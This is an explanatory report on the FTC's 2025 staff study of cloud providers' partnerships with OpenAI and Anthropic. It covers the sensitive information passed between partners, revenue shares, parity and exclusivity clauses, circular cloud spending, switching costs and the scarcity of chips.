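# The FTC's 2025 staff report on AI cloud partnerships and the sharing of sensitive information

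## How the partnerships formed and what the FTC asked, 2019 to 2024

On 17 January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, released a staff report called *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covers three partnerships between companies that rent out computing power and companies that train large AI models: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff warned that the partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers, and give those providers confidential information about companies they also compete with.

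### What each side wanted

Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running a vast collection of text, images or other data through a program. The program adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the outputs are good. Inference happens each time the finished model answers a user. Both stages involve enormous numbers of calculations that can run side by side, and AI chips are processors suited to this work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics.

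Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A developer therefore needs investors and a supply of chips, which it can get from a cloud provider. The provider owns the data centres, servers, cooling and networks, and customers rent what they need over the internet. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. According to FTC staff, OpenAI and Anthropic had until then relied only on cloud providers for computing on the scale they needed.

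A developer of large models is both a big customer for a cloud provider and a supplier of models that the provider can sell. Amazon (Bedrock), Microsoft (Azure AI Model Catalog) and Google (Vertex AI) each run a model platform, a cloud service on which customers choose among models from several developers. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, runs a voice assistant on models it reaches through Bedrock. Developers also sell directly through a first-party API (application programming interface), a paid channel through which another company's software sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets an answer back.

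A business that wants Anthropic's Claude models can therefore buy access from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, so Anthropic competes for that sale with its own investors. Google also builds the Gemini models, Amazon builds Titan and Nova, and Microsoft builds Phi, and each company offers its own models on the same platform as other developers' models. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes how Google sells computing to Anthropic, distributes Claude, and develops a leading rival to it. A cloud provider that competes with its partner has a reason to look at the partner's sensitive information that an ordinary provider lacks, which is why FTC staff cared about what passes between the partners.

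### Microsoft and OpenAI

Amazon supplied OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did. The details come from exhibits in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents and cautioned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. In 2016 OpenAI was receiving $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI then negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft staff saw a chance to win a prominent customer and a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service.

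The arrangement nearly lapsed after OpenAI asked in 2017 for 10,000 GPU servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, and Google took the work. In a January 2018 email that Arab News quoted during the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing and "how if shared with us it could help us get ahead". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". These two emails cannot establish the company's motives, but they show that senior executives wanted more than payment for computing well before the first investment.

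By June 2019 Scott had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models, and Nadella forwarded his email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain the deal. Hood expected the main financial return to come from Azure revenue. The following month Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the joint announcement, Microsoft (2019) said that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that the two companies would build supercomputers together. Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, described the investment as a way to gain a prominent cloud customer. OpenAI (2019) said it took the investment because its research "requires a lot of capital for computational power" and building a product to pay for it would have meant changing its focus. It also named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider.

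In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, which it did not disclose until January 2023. That month it announced a further $10 billion investment, weeks after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had become a worldwide success. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planners in early 2023 were aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested.

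### Anthropic's two backers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it took money from two cloud providers, Google and Amazon. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter that gave Google certain rights. Google invested $550 million in 2023 and pledged another $2 billion that October, with $500 million paid at once and the rest over time, as Silicon Republic reported. Amazon had announced a partnership with Anthropic a month earlier, with an investment of up to $4 billion.

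Neither investor received voting shares, according to press reports that FTC staff cited. Both gained the right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA, in its summary of the Amazon case, also listed a right to early notice of any change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. Google's agreements to supply computing and distribute Claude were not exclusive, so Anthropic was freer to work with other cloud providers than OpenAI was at the time.

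The FTC report gives these publicly reported totals:

| Partnership | Total | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | $13 billion in funding commitments, plus a reported $750 million in October 2024 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | $4 billion from the 2023 agreement, plus $4 billion announced in November 2024 |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | $550 million in 2023, plus the pledge of up to $2 billion |

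The investments total $24.3 billion, including money promised but not yet paid by January 2025. The developers promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services.

### Why the FTC opened a study

US law requires companies to notify the authorities before certain large mergers and acquisitions, but these deals fell outside that requirement. Fortune reported in January 2024 that Microsoft did not notify them because its stake in OpenAI did not amount to control under US law, and because OpenAI was a nonprofit. Google and Amazon used convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares, and companies have to notify only when the debt converts.

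In an internal memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, OpenAI described Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. Those decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto even though it had no board seat.

Terms like these do not appear in press releases. The CMA learned of the rights in Google's side letter only in April 2024, eighteen months after the letter's first version, while examining Amazon's deal. FTC staff said they opened their own inquiry because public information left gaps in their understanding of the partnerships.

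The FTC issued its orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require a company to answer written questions and file reports on its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. Companies must comply, but receiving an order does not mean a company is accused of wrongdoing. In an earlier study, published in 2021, the FTC used the same power to count 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had made without having to report them.

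An enforcement investigation starts from a suspected breach of the law and can end in a lawsuit. A merger review addresses a narrower legal question. In the Google–Anthropic case, before the CMA could consider harm to competition, it had to decide whether Google had gained at least "material influence" over Anthropic's policy, and whether Anthropic's British turnover or the companies' share of supply was large enough to bring the deal within its powers. A Section 6(b) study doesn't require the FTC to meet such a threshold, and it ends in a report rather than a ruling, although the FTC may use what it learns to open an investigation. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter warned when the study began that studying a market is no substitute for enforcement.

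### The five requests

The commissioners voted 3-0 for the study, and on 25 January 2024 the FTC announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each had 45 days to respond. The FTC asked every company for:

1. All agreements behind the partnership, including term sheets and side letters, with an explanation of each strategic reason for it.
2. Documents sufficient to show how the partners dealt with and influenced each other: decisions on product launches, pricing and hiring, the subjects and dates of regular meetings, and any board seats or other oversight rights.
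3. All analyses for senior management of the deal's effects, including effects on competition and on the company's own market position.
4. Senior management documents from 1 January 2022 onwards on exclusivity, privileged access, restrictions on the partner's pricing, competition in cloud computing and AI, and the company's willingness to supply others.
5. Everything it had given to other governments, foreign ones included, in inquiries on the same matters.

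The wording of the FTC's requests limited what staff could find. Much of the request for internal papers covered only documents prepared by or for senior management, so it largely excluded engineers' everyday files. For exclusivity and competition, it covered only papers from 2022 onward and missed the first years of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which is one reason the later court exhibits are so useful. The FTC also did not explicitly ask what confidential information a cloud provider received or which of its teams could see it. Staff pieced that together from contracts, meeting notes and strategy papers. In a blog post on the day it published the report, the FTC still listed as an open question how cloud providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams.

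The companies supplied material through September 2024. From then until January 2025, staff had only public sources. By the report's figures, $4.75 billion of the $24.3 billion falls in this later period, including all of Amazon's second $4 billion investment. Amazon also became Anthropic's "primary training partner" with that investment, and staff had to rely on the companies' announcements for the terms.

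### Confidentiality and the limits staff set

The FTC's secretary promised in the cover letter to the orders (Tabor, 2024) that the agency would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It would also give ten days' notice before disclosing any submission that a company had marked confidential, subject to exceptions in the FTC Act.

In the report, FTC staff referred to "one CSP partner" (CSP stands for cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership", and blacked out names, numbers and sometimes most of a sentence. Because the study covered only three partnerships, "multiple partnerships" can mean only two or three, and "at least one" may mean exactly one. Readers usually cannot tell whether a finding concerns Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so they cannot check it against what is publicly known about that company. They also cannot safely combine the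 findings to describe a typical deal, since staff noted that each term they described may not apply to every partnership.

Staff wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They used "market" in its everyday sense and did not define an antitrust market. They wrote that judging the effect on competition would require facts from other market participants, but the FTC had sent no orders to any of them, including Nvidia, smaller cloud companies, rival developers and business customers. Staff also cautioned against applying their analysis to other partnerships between cloud providers and developers.

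The FTC announced that the commissioners voted 5-0 to let staff publish the report, but a staff report does not bind them. Two of them stressed the limits of its evidence. Ferguson called the study "notably narrow in scope" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025), and Holyoak described its basis as "snapshots" of the partnerships (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

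### Inquiries abroad

Other authorities were also looking at the same companies. In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. In February the French competition authority opened an inquiry into generative AI that covered the Microsoft, Amazon and Google investments. In a joint statement that year, announced by the Justice Department, the heads of the American, British and EU competition authorities pledged to use their powers to keep AI markets competitive.

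The CMA went furthest, and by the time the FTC report appeared it had closed both Anthropic cases. It ended the Amazon inquiry on 27 September 2024 because, according to Digital Policy Alert, Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' share of supply was below 25%. It ended the Google inquiry on 19 November after finding no material influence. Both decisions were about jurisdiction, so the CMA did not assess whether the partnerships harmed competition. It did assess competition when Microsoft hired the core team of another developer, Inflection. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA found that it had jurisdiction but cleared the deal because Inflection's British presence was small. It had not yet reached a decision on the oldest and largest partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. It had invited comments in December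 2023, and its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists no further step until March 2025.

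## What the report found about sensitive information, January 2025

The report discusses sensitive information in two sections. Section 4 describes the partnerships' terms and what the companies wrote about them internally. Section 5.3 considers how a cloud provider might use what it learns. Several of the most revealing documents appear only in Section 5.3, which is in the part of the report that Ferguson rejected as speculation.

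FTC staff documented that cloud providers could see a good deal of their AI partners' sensitive information, in one case down to weekly figures. They found much less about whether seeing it changed what the providers built or sold. They offered no evidence of harm to competition, which occurs only if customers end up with worse or more expensive products, now or later.

### Models, code and training methods

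In multiple partnerships, the cloud provider had access to some of the developer's core technology, a term staff used for the models, the training methods and the related source code. In certain cases the provider also had the right to test or commercialise what it received. The partners' access extended to model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying a model, whereas an ordinary API customer sees only a model's answers, which reveal little about how the developer built it. Early in one partnership, the provider's list of possible collaborations included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge about the first and usually most expensive stage of training.

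At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge", which staff took to mean a way to learn how to develop advanced models and become a significant maker of them. But the sentence they quoted says only that partnerships would serve as a bridge "until our own model is competitive". That could simply mean that the provider needed a good model to sell in the meantime. Another passage supports staff's reading better. One provider wrote that by partnering it could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining these models, and that if it waited for its own models to mature it might miss the chance to develop the necessary intellectual property. But executives at one provider agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense, given what they had invested in their partner. This could be a different provider or the same one at another time.

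One respondent described a risk that cloud providers would be "cloning" their partners' research. Staff quoted only that word and did not say whether a developer or a provider wrote it. The quotation shows that at least one company took the risk seriously enough to write it down, but it is not evidence that any provider copied anything.

Public sources name the companies in one case. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an exclusive licence that let Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept identical rights, and the licence excluded some technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence (which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). OpenAI also had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted the details. In November 2023 Nadella said that if OpenAI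 disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The two companies have since rewritten these terms. This evidence confirms that at least one of the three partnerships carried very broad rights, but it doesn't identify the company behind any anonymous passage in the FTC report.

### Engineers inside the partner's teams

A model's developers know things that a licence to use it does not convey, such as which experiments failed or why a training run keeps crashing. At least one partnership provided for the exchange of employees, who could join teams at the other company, develop products there and spend most of their working time with it. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology.

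Another document recorded an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner to speed up inference, support training, study new model designs and improve fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This work is useful to both sides, but an engineer probably couldn't do it without learning how the partner's models work. FTC staff listed employee exchanges among the ways development methods passed between partners, but did not trace any particular method from a developer into a provider's own model.

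Developers wanted some of this contact. They secured technical support from their cloud providers and met with them regularly to resolve problems that were "blocking" the developers' work.

### Revenue and customers

At least one provider could see customer counts and other figures for its partner's first-party API, and also viewed weekly revenue trends and updates on customers. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to supply financial and performance information. One respondent described developers' financial information as "very sensitive".

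A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer needs revenue figures to value its stake. It also has reason to want weekly figures, which could show whether the developer's direct sales were growing at the expense of the provider's own model platform. Staff noted that a provider might not get such data without the partnership.

Providers also learned what computing their partners would need. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected its chips, networks, software and data centres to compete better against a rival whose name staff redacted. Companies must choose the sites and equipment for data centres well before customers arrive, so it helps to know early what a leading developer will want. Other cloud providers would lose out, but the developer might well gain, because its partner would be building what it needs.

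### Outputs as training data

At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In this method, a company asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company's model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without the company seeing the weights or the original training data. The provider wrote that the outputs could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data.

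This is the clearest case in the report of a provider intending to use a partner's work to improve a competing product. Staff did not report whether the provider carried out this plan, whether the resulting models improved, or whether the developer had agreed to it. Another provider expressed interest in accessing its partner's data directly, but staff did not say that it succeeded.

### Chips designed together

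Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips, and multiple providers cited joint chip development as a feature of their partnerships. Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future generations of the Trainium chip. Altman said that OpenAI had helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip and test it with OpenAI's models.

A chip designer has to decide, for example, how much memory to include and how fast chips should pass data to one another. The best choices depend on the models the chips will run, so useful feedback from a developer probably contains hints about the models it is building or planning. Staff listed "confidential chip co-design" among the things the partners shared. In at least one partnership, one of the companies involved estimated that the joint work had given the provider's chips better performance for their price.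 One provider also recorded in board notes that the partnership had brought it early access to hardware innovations.

### Board seats, consultation and advance notice

At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff said that providers had used such rights to varying degrees.

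Microsoft's board rights at OpenAI are publicly known. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. It never did, but Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer, who could follow the board's discussions but not vote. It gave up that right in July 2024, and a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI. The CMA also found regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior management.

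Despite this contact, Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

Rights over a developer's business can also give a cloud partner information about other companies. According to the CMA, OpenAI approached Microsoft in the first half of 2023 about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. The published decision shows that Microsoft learned about a competitor's plans from OpenAI, but it does not establish that Microsoft stopped the collaboration, because much of the surrounding text is redacted.

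Consultation rights are more common. In the Google–Anthropic case, the CMA found that other investors in Anthropic held the same or similar rights to consult its management, and that Google had no right to a board seat. Unlike a financial investor with the same right, however, Google sells a competing model.

### What a model platform reveals

A cloud provider can see usage of every model it hosts, including models from developers it has no partnership with. In May 2024, Microsoft reported nearly 1,700 models in its Azure catalogue. The provider learns which industries are adopting AI, how heavily they use it, and which models customers choose, including how its own compare with others.

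Staff had evidence that at least one provider had data on how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and that it used this data to make business decisions. Staff did not say publicly which decisions. This omission matters because a provider might use the data to order more chips or to choose a competitor's product to imitate.

Suppose a provider hosts an outside developer's model in three sizes. The largest is the most capable and the smallest is the cheapest, but customers spend the most on the middle one.

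1. The provider records which size each customer uses. Staff accepted that a provider would have revenue figures for its own platform, because it has to bill for the service.
2. It compares those sales with sales of its own models and takes the result into account when it plans its business. Staff documented this much for at least one provider.
3. It decides to build a middle-sized model of its own. Staff suggested that usage data could inform such a choice, but they called it an open question how far providers do this. They also raised the opposite possibility, that a provider sees another company's model succeeding and stays out of that field.
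4. It launches the model and wins customers from the developer. Staff inferred a potential advantage here and gave no example.
5. The developer earns less and invests less in its next model. This would be a harm to competition if customers lost more from the missing model than they gained from the new one. Nothing in the report tests it.

A provider can learn from usage figures what to build but not how to build it. If it hosts a model without partnering with the developer, it has to work out the method itself. A partner may also have the developer's training methods, model outputs and visiting engineers, so the combination is more worrying than platform data alone. Staff did not document any provider combining these sources.

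### Why competition law is concerned, and the case for sharing

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists sharing competitively sensitive information, along with price fixing and dividing up markets, among the antitrust concerns that collaboration between AI developers can raise. Companies compete harder when they are unsure what their rivals will do. If two rivals know each other's prices and launch plans, they can avoid competing hard without agreeing to do so. Sharing can also discourage research, because a developer that expects a rival to see and copy its best ideas has less reason to spend money on finding them.

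The concern about copying applies more to these partnerships than the concern about coordination, because much of the information goes to a supplier that also makes rival products. One provider told the FTC that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the provider. Coordination could still be a problem where a developer sells through two providers' platforms, because the developer then has sales figures for both. Staff observed that a provider would not normally see revenue from a rival's platform. They did not say publicly that any provider had received such figures.

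Staff most emphasized the advantage a provider could gain over cloud companies without a partner. They wrote that measuring it might require finding out what those other companies can already learn. Without that information, the size of the advantage is unclear, because the partnerships add little if most large providers can get similar insights from their own customers.

Companies also have good reasons to share sensitive information. Until 2024, as Felstead recounts, the FTC and the Justice Department told companies in joint guidelines that "competitors sometimes need to collaborate", for instance to fund expensive innovation. Two companies cannot design a chip for a particular kind of model if neither will describe its part of the problem, and a provider cannot repair a failing service without seeing what went wrong. Much of what staff described would be expected in any serious and honest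 engineering project between two companies.

Billing also explains some of the access. A provider needs to know about sales on its own platform to bill for them, but it doesn't need weekly figures on a developer's direct sales, and billing doesn't justify passing billing data to the people who plan competing models.

Developers also received information from the cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run services such as search engines, productivity software and advertising systems, and much of the data these collect can't be gathered from the public web. In at least one case, a developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its provider's products. One provider wrote, in a partly redacted sentence that mentions customer data and traffic, that its partner would use the provider's own data. A two-way exchange is fairer to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't help a developer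 without such a partner, which would compete with better-informed companies on both sides of the exchange.

### Confidentiality terms and internal barriers

The risk from sharing this information depends heavily on what a provider is allowed to do with it. Contracts between companies often limit the use of confidential material to a stated purpose. A company can also set up an internal barrier, so that staff who support a partner or manage the investment cannot pass what they learn to staff who build competing products. With strong barriers, a provider could receive weekly revenue figures without its model developers seeing them.

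The FTC report does not discuss either safeguard or claim that the companies lacked them. Staff had asked for the partnership agreements, so they should have had any confidentiality clauses in them. They may have left these clauses out of the report to protect the companies' secrets, or because they were studying what the partners shared rather than the limits on sharing. Either way, the report gives evidence of access but not the terms that governed it.

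Embedded engineers would make any such barrier harder to maintain. A company can restrict access to files, but an engineer who returns from a year with a partner's training team will remember what worked there. Contracts can bar that engineer from certain projects for a time, but the report does not say whether the contracts in these partnerships did.

At least one provider had said publicly that different people decided on its investment and negotiated the developer's spending commitment. Staff checked this claim against internal documents, which suggested that multiple respondents nevertheless saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked. Staff published no similar check on whether a partner's secrets reached the teams building a provider's own models.

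## The report's warnings about computing power and lock-in, and the dissents, January 2025

Besides sharing sensitive information with their cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up part of their future profits or revenue, promised to spend billions on computing, and in some cases accepted limits on how they could sell their own models. FTC staff warned that these terms could make it too costly for the two developers to leave their providers, and could leave other developers short of chips and engineers.

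### Revenue shares, parity and exclusivity

A provider with a stake in a developer gains when the developer's value rises. Internal documents confirmed that companies in multiple partnerships also shared revenue. According to press reports cited by staff, this included revenue from the developer's first-party API, so a provider could earn money even from customers who bypassed its own model platform. The press had also reported that Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were capped at $92 billion, the amount Microsoft's planners were aiming for in early 2023. Some respondents saw an outright acquisition of the developer as possible, though others were less receptive.

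Some contracts also affected what a developer could sell through its own channels. A parity clause requires a developer to treat the provider's platform at least as well as another sales channel. One provider said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers, and that it had also sought equal features, support, regional availability, pricing, marketing and pay for salespeople. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on the provider's platform equal to those on its own API.

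Suppose a developer under such a clause finishes a much better model and wants to draw business customers to its own API. It can't release the model there a month early or keep a substantially better version for direct customers. It has to compete with the provider on price or service, because both sell the same product. If the contract also required equal prices, the developer couldn't undercut the provider either, but staff did not say publicly whether the provider that wanted this requirement got it.

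There is a reasonable case for parity. A provider might not invest in servers and salespeople for a model if the developer could keep the best version for itself, and cloud customers benefit from getting new models immediately. The clause may also be only a small burden for some developers, since one respondent wrote that a developer intended to prioritize cloud platforms over its own services.

Exclusivity restricts a developer more, because it rules out other suppliers. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reaffirmed their 2019 exclusivity for research, products and API services, though they have since relaxed it. Staff found that multiple partnerships restricted dealings with other cloud providers or companies. These restrictions varied, and the public version of the report does not show which company accepted which ones.

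In return, the developers got computing on a scale that few companies could otherwise obtain. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI, describing it as one of the five most powerful publicly known. Some partners got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones, and Google was advertising about 56% off some GPU servers for a three-year commitment. But staff had not studied what other large customers negotiate privately, so they could not tell whether the partners got an unusually good deal.

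### Circular spending

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (Confino, *What is Anthropic?*, 2023). According to press reports cited by FTC staff, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an average of $0.8 billion a year. If Amazon invested the full amount, Anthropic would have spent the same amount on Amazon's cloud by the end of the contract, and Amazon would still own its stake. Anthropic also committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, or $1.18 for each dollar of the $2.55 billion Google had invested or pledged. Public reports described OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft only as "billions", so the same ratio can't be calculated.

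Even with these ratios, Amazon and Google paid something for their stakes, because computing costs money to provide. Suppose each dollar of computing costs Amazon 60 cents in chips, power and staff (an invented figure). If Amazon invests $4 billion in Anthropic and gets it all back as payment for computing, it has in effect bought its shares for the $2.4 billion it spends providing that computing.

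Even this understates the cost of the deal if chips are scarce. If Amazon could have sold the same computing to someone else at the same price, it would have earned the $4 billion without investing in Anthropic, and the shares would have cost it the full $4 billion. So circular spending makes a stake cheaper only to the extent that the provider would otherwise have struggled to sell the computing. One provider wrote that it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. The provider meant this as reassurance about the downside, but the statement also implies that it expected to have other uses for the servers.

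The ratios are also rough, because they compare the most a provider might invest with the least a developer must spend. If Anthropic's commitment to Google related only to the $2 billion pledge of October 2023, the ratio would be $1.50 instead of $1.18. Anthropic also had other investors and paying customers, so nobody can say whose dollars went to Amazon, and it would have had to buy computing from someone anyway. The providers' own documents are better evidence that they linked their investments to cloud spending. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership.

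The sums have since grown much larger. The new minimum commitments come from Anthropic's amended prospectus, the disclosure a company files before it sells shares to the public, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The new investment figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) and *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

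| Deal | Investment | Minimum cloud spending | Spending per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, 2023 | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion over five years | $1.00 |
| Google–Anthropic, 2023 | Up to $2.55 billion | $3 billion | $1.18 |
| Amazon–Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $25 billion more | $110.0 billion over ten years | $4.40 |
| Google–Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $40 billion more | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $3.03 |

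A higher ratio means the arrangement is less circular. In 2023, Amazon's investment could have covered Anthropic's whole commitment. In 2026, its new investment could cover less than a quarter, and Anthropic has to find the rest from customers and other investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Google's share may turn out smaller than the table suggests.

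For now, Anthropic's revenue covers its computing costs. Sean gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, against $9.9 billion spent on computing and infrastructure. But sales could fall while its computing commitments stay fixed, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

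### What it costs to leave

Spending commitments and exclusivity create contractual switching costs. A developer that has promised to spend $0.8 billion a year with Amazon must pay for that computing even if a rival offers something better. How much this restricts the developer depends on how much computing it needs in total. The low end of Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026 was $5 billion to train one model. At that price, Anthropic could have met its yearly minimum with about a sixth of one model's training bill and bought the rest of its computing elsewhere. An exclusivity clause would have prevented this, however small the spending commitment.

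FTC staff also suspected that providers could get longer commitments by bundling them with investment and scarce computing power. A developer in urgent need of money and chips might accept terms it would refuse if it could get each separately. Staff couldn't say whether separate deals were available. They added that a developer might have to stay with its provider to receive future investments and might face egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. They gave no estimate of these fees for either developer.

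Switching cloud providers can require a developer to rewrite software. Engineers usually program the chips that train a model with the chip designer's own tools. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, so a developer that changes chips must rewrite the code that interacts directly with them. A developer that uses Nvidia GPUs can at least find the same chips at another cloud company. Amazon's chips and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) were available only through those companies' own clouds, so developers using them had to change chips if they left the provider.

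At least one provider wanted its partnership partly so that a major developer would not train only on a competitor's chips. That could reduce dependence on Nvidia but create a new dependence on the provider. Staff quoted a press report that moving to Amazon's Trainium chips could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds or lease its own data centres.

Staff used OpenAI's public code as evidence of how long a move takes. A change dated 2 December 2020 to the code for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, has the label "move to azure". Staff inferred that OpenAI was still migrating 17 months after the July 2019 deal.

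This is weak evidence. In February 2021 gpt-2-simple, an independent tool for using GPT-2, changed the address from which it downloaded the model from Google's cloud to Azure, according to a release note on SourceForge (2021). The "move to azure" label may therefore refer only to where OpenAI stored files for public download, which it could easily have left until last. Microsoft had already announced OpenAI's supercomputer by then, so at least some of the most demanding work had probably moved much earlier. The label is consistent with a slow migration, but it doesn't show how long the important parts took or what they cost.

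Anthropic's later experience is more informative, because it became a very large user of Amazon's chips without becoming confined to them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported using over one million Trainium2 chips, and according to Amazon the new ten-year commitment also covers future generations of Trainium. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which took "years of significant investment". Anthropic has also begun leasing capacity in data centres that other partners will run for it, partly to depend less on its competitors.

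So a rich developer can overcome the technical barriers, but many smaller ones probably couldn't afford to. The contracts are harder to escape. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel its commitment to Amazon only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference, even if it has moved its work to another company's chips.

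### Scarce chips and rare engineers

When chips are scarce, a cloud provider has to divide them among its own model builders, the partner it has invested in, and other developers that compete with both. FTC staff worried that the investment might lead the provider to limit other developers' access to chips.

A provider's incentive to turn away outside developers depends partly on the size of its stake in its partner. Suppose a provider turns away a developer and loses $100 of profit on computing. The developer's customers switch to the provider's partner, which earns an extra $300. If the provider receives half of the partner's profits, it gains $150, which more than covers the loss. With 12%, which Rijo gives as the limit on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, it would gain only $36 and lose money overall. But the provider may also gain if the partner needs more computing or some customers choose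 the provider's own models, so a small stake does not remove the concern.

Staff also saw a risk from exclusivity. If OpenAI or Anthropic must buy only from its cloud partner, other cloud companies lose a customer large enough to pay for their expansion. With fewer large cloud companies, all AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have fewer suppliers to choose from.

There is good evidence that computing was scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Developers told reporters they waited months for AI chips. Staff dated these waits to late 2023, although the article they cited appeared in April of that year. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that "we are constrained on AI capacity", and in October Amazon described a shortage of chips.

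One provider complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", whose steep discounts encouraged hoarding. Large customers were evidently crowding out small ones, but this is not evidence that providers denied GPUs to other developers to help their partners. The public version does not identify the large customers, and the writer called the situation a problem, which suggests it was not a deliberate strategy. Even a provider with no investments might favour customers who buy in bulk and sign long contracts. Staff reported no case of a provider refusing an outside developer on terms it would have accepted from its partner, which they would have needed to show favouritism. They also said it was unclear whether the start-ups' position had changed since 2023.

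Staff wrote that whether competition suffers would depend on the available substitutes, the competitive importance of the product, and conditions among cloud providers and developers. It could also depend on whether the partners used their relationship to coordinate what they sold. A start-up that Azure turns away loses little if a smaller cloud company can rent it the same GPUs at a similar price. If every large cluster is already committed, the start-up may have to train a smaller model or give up.

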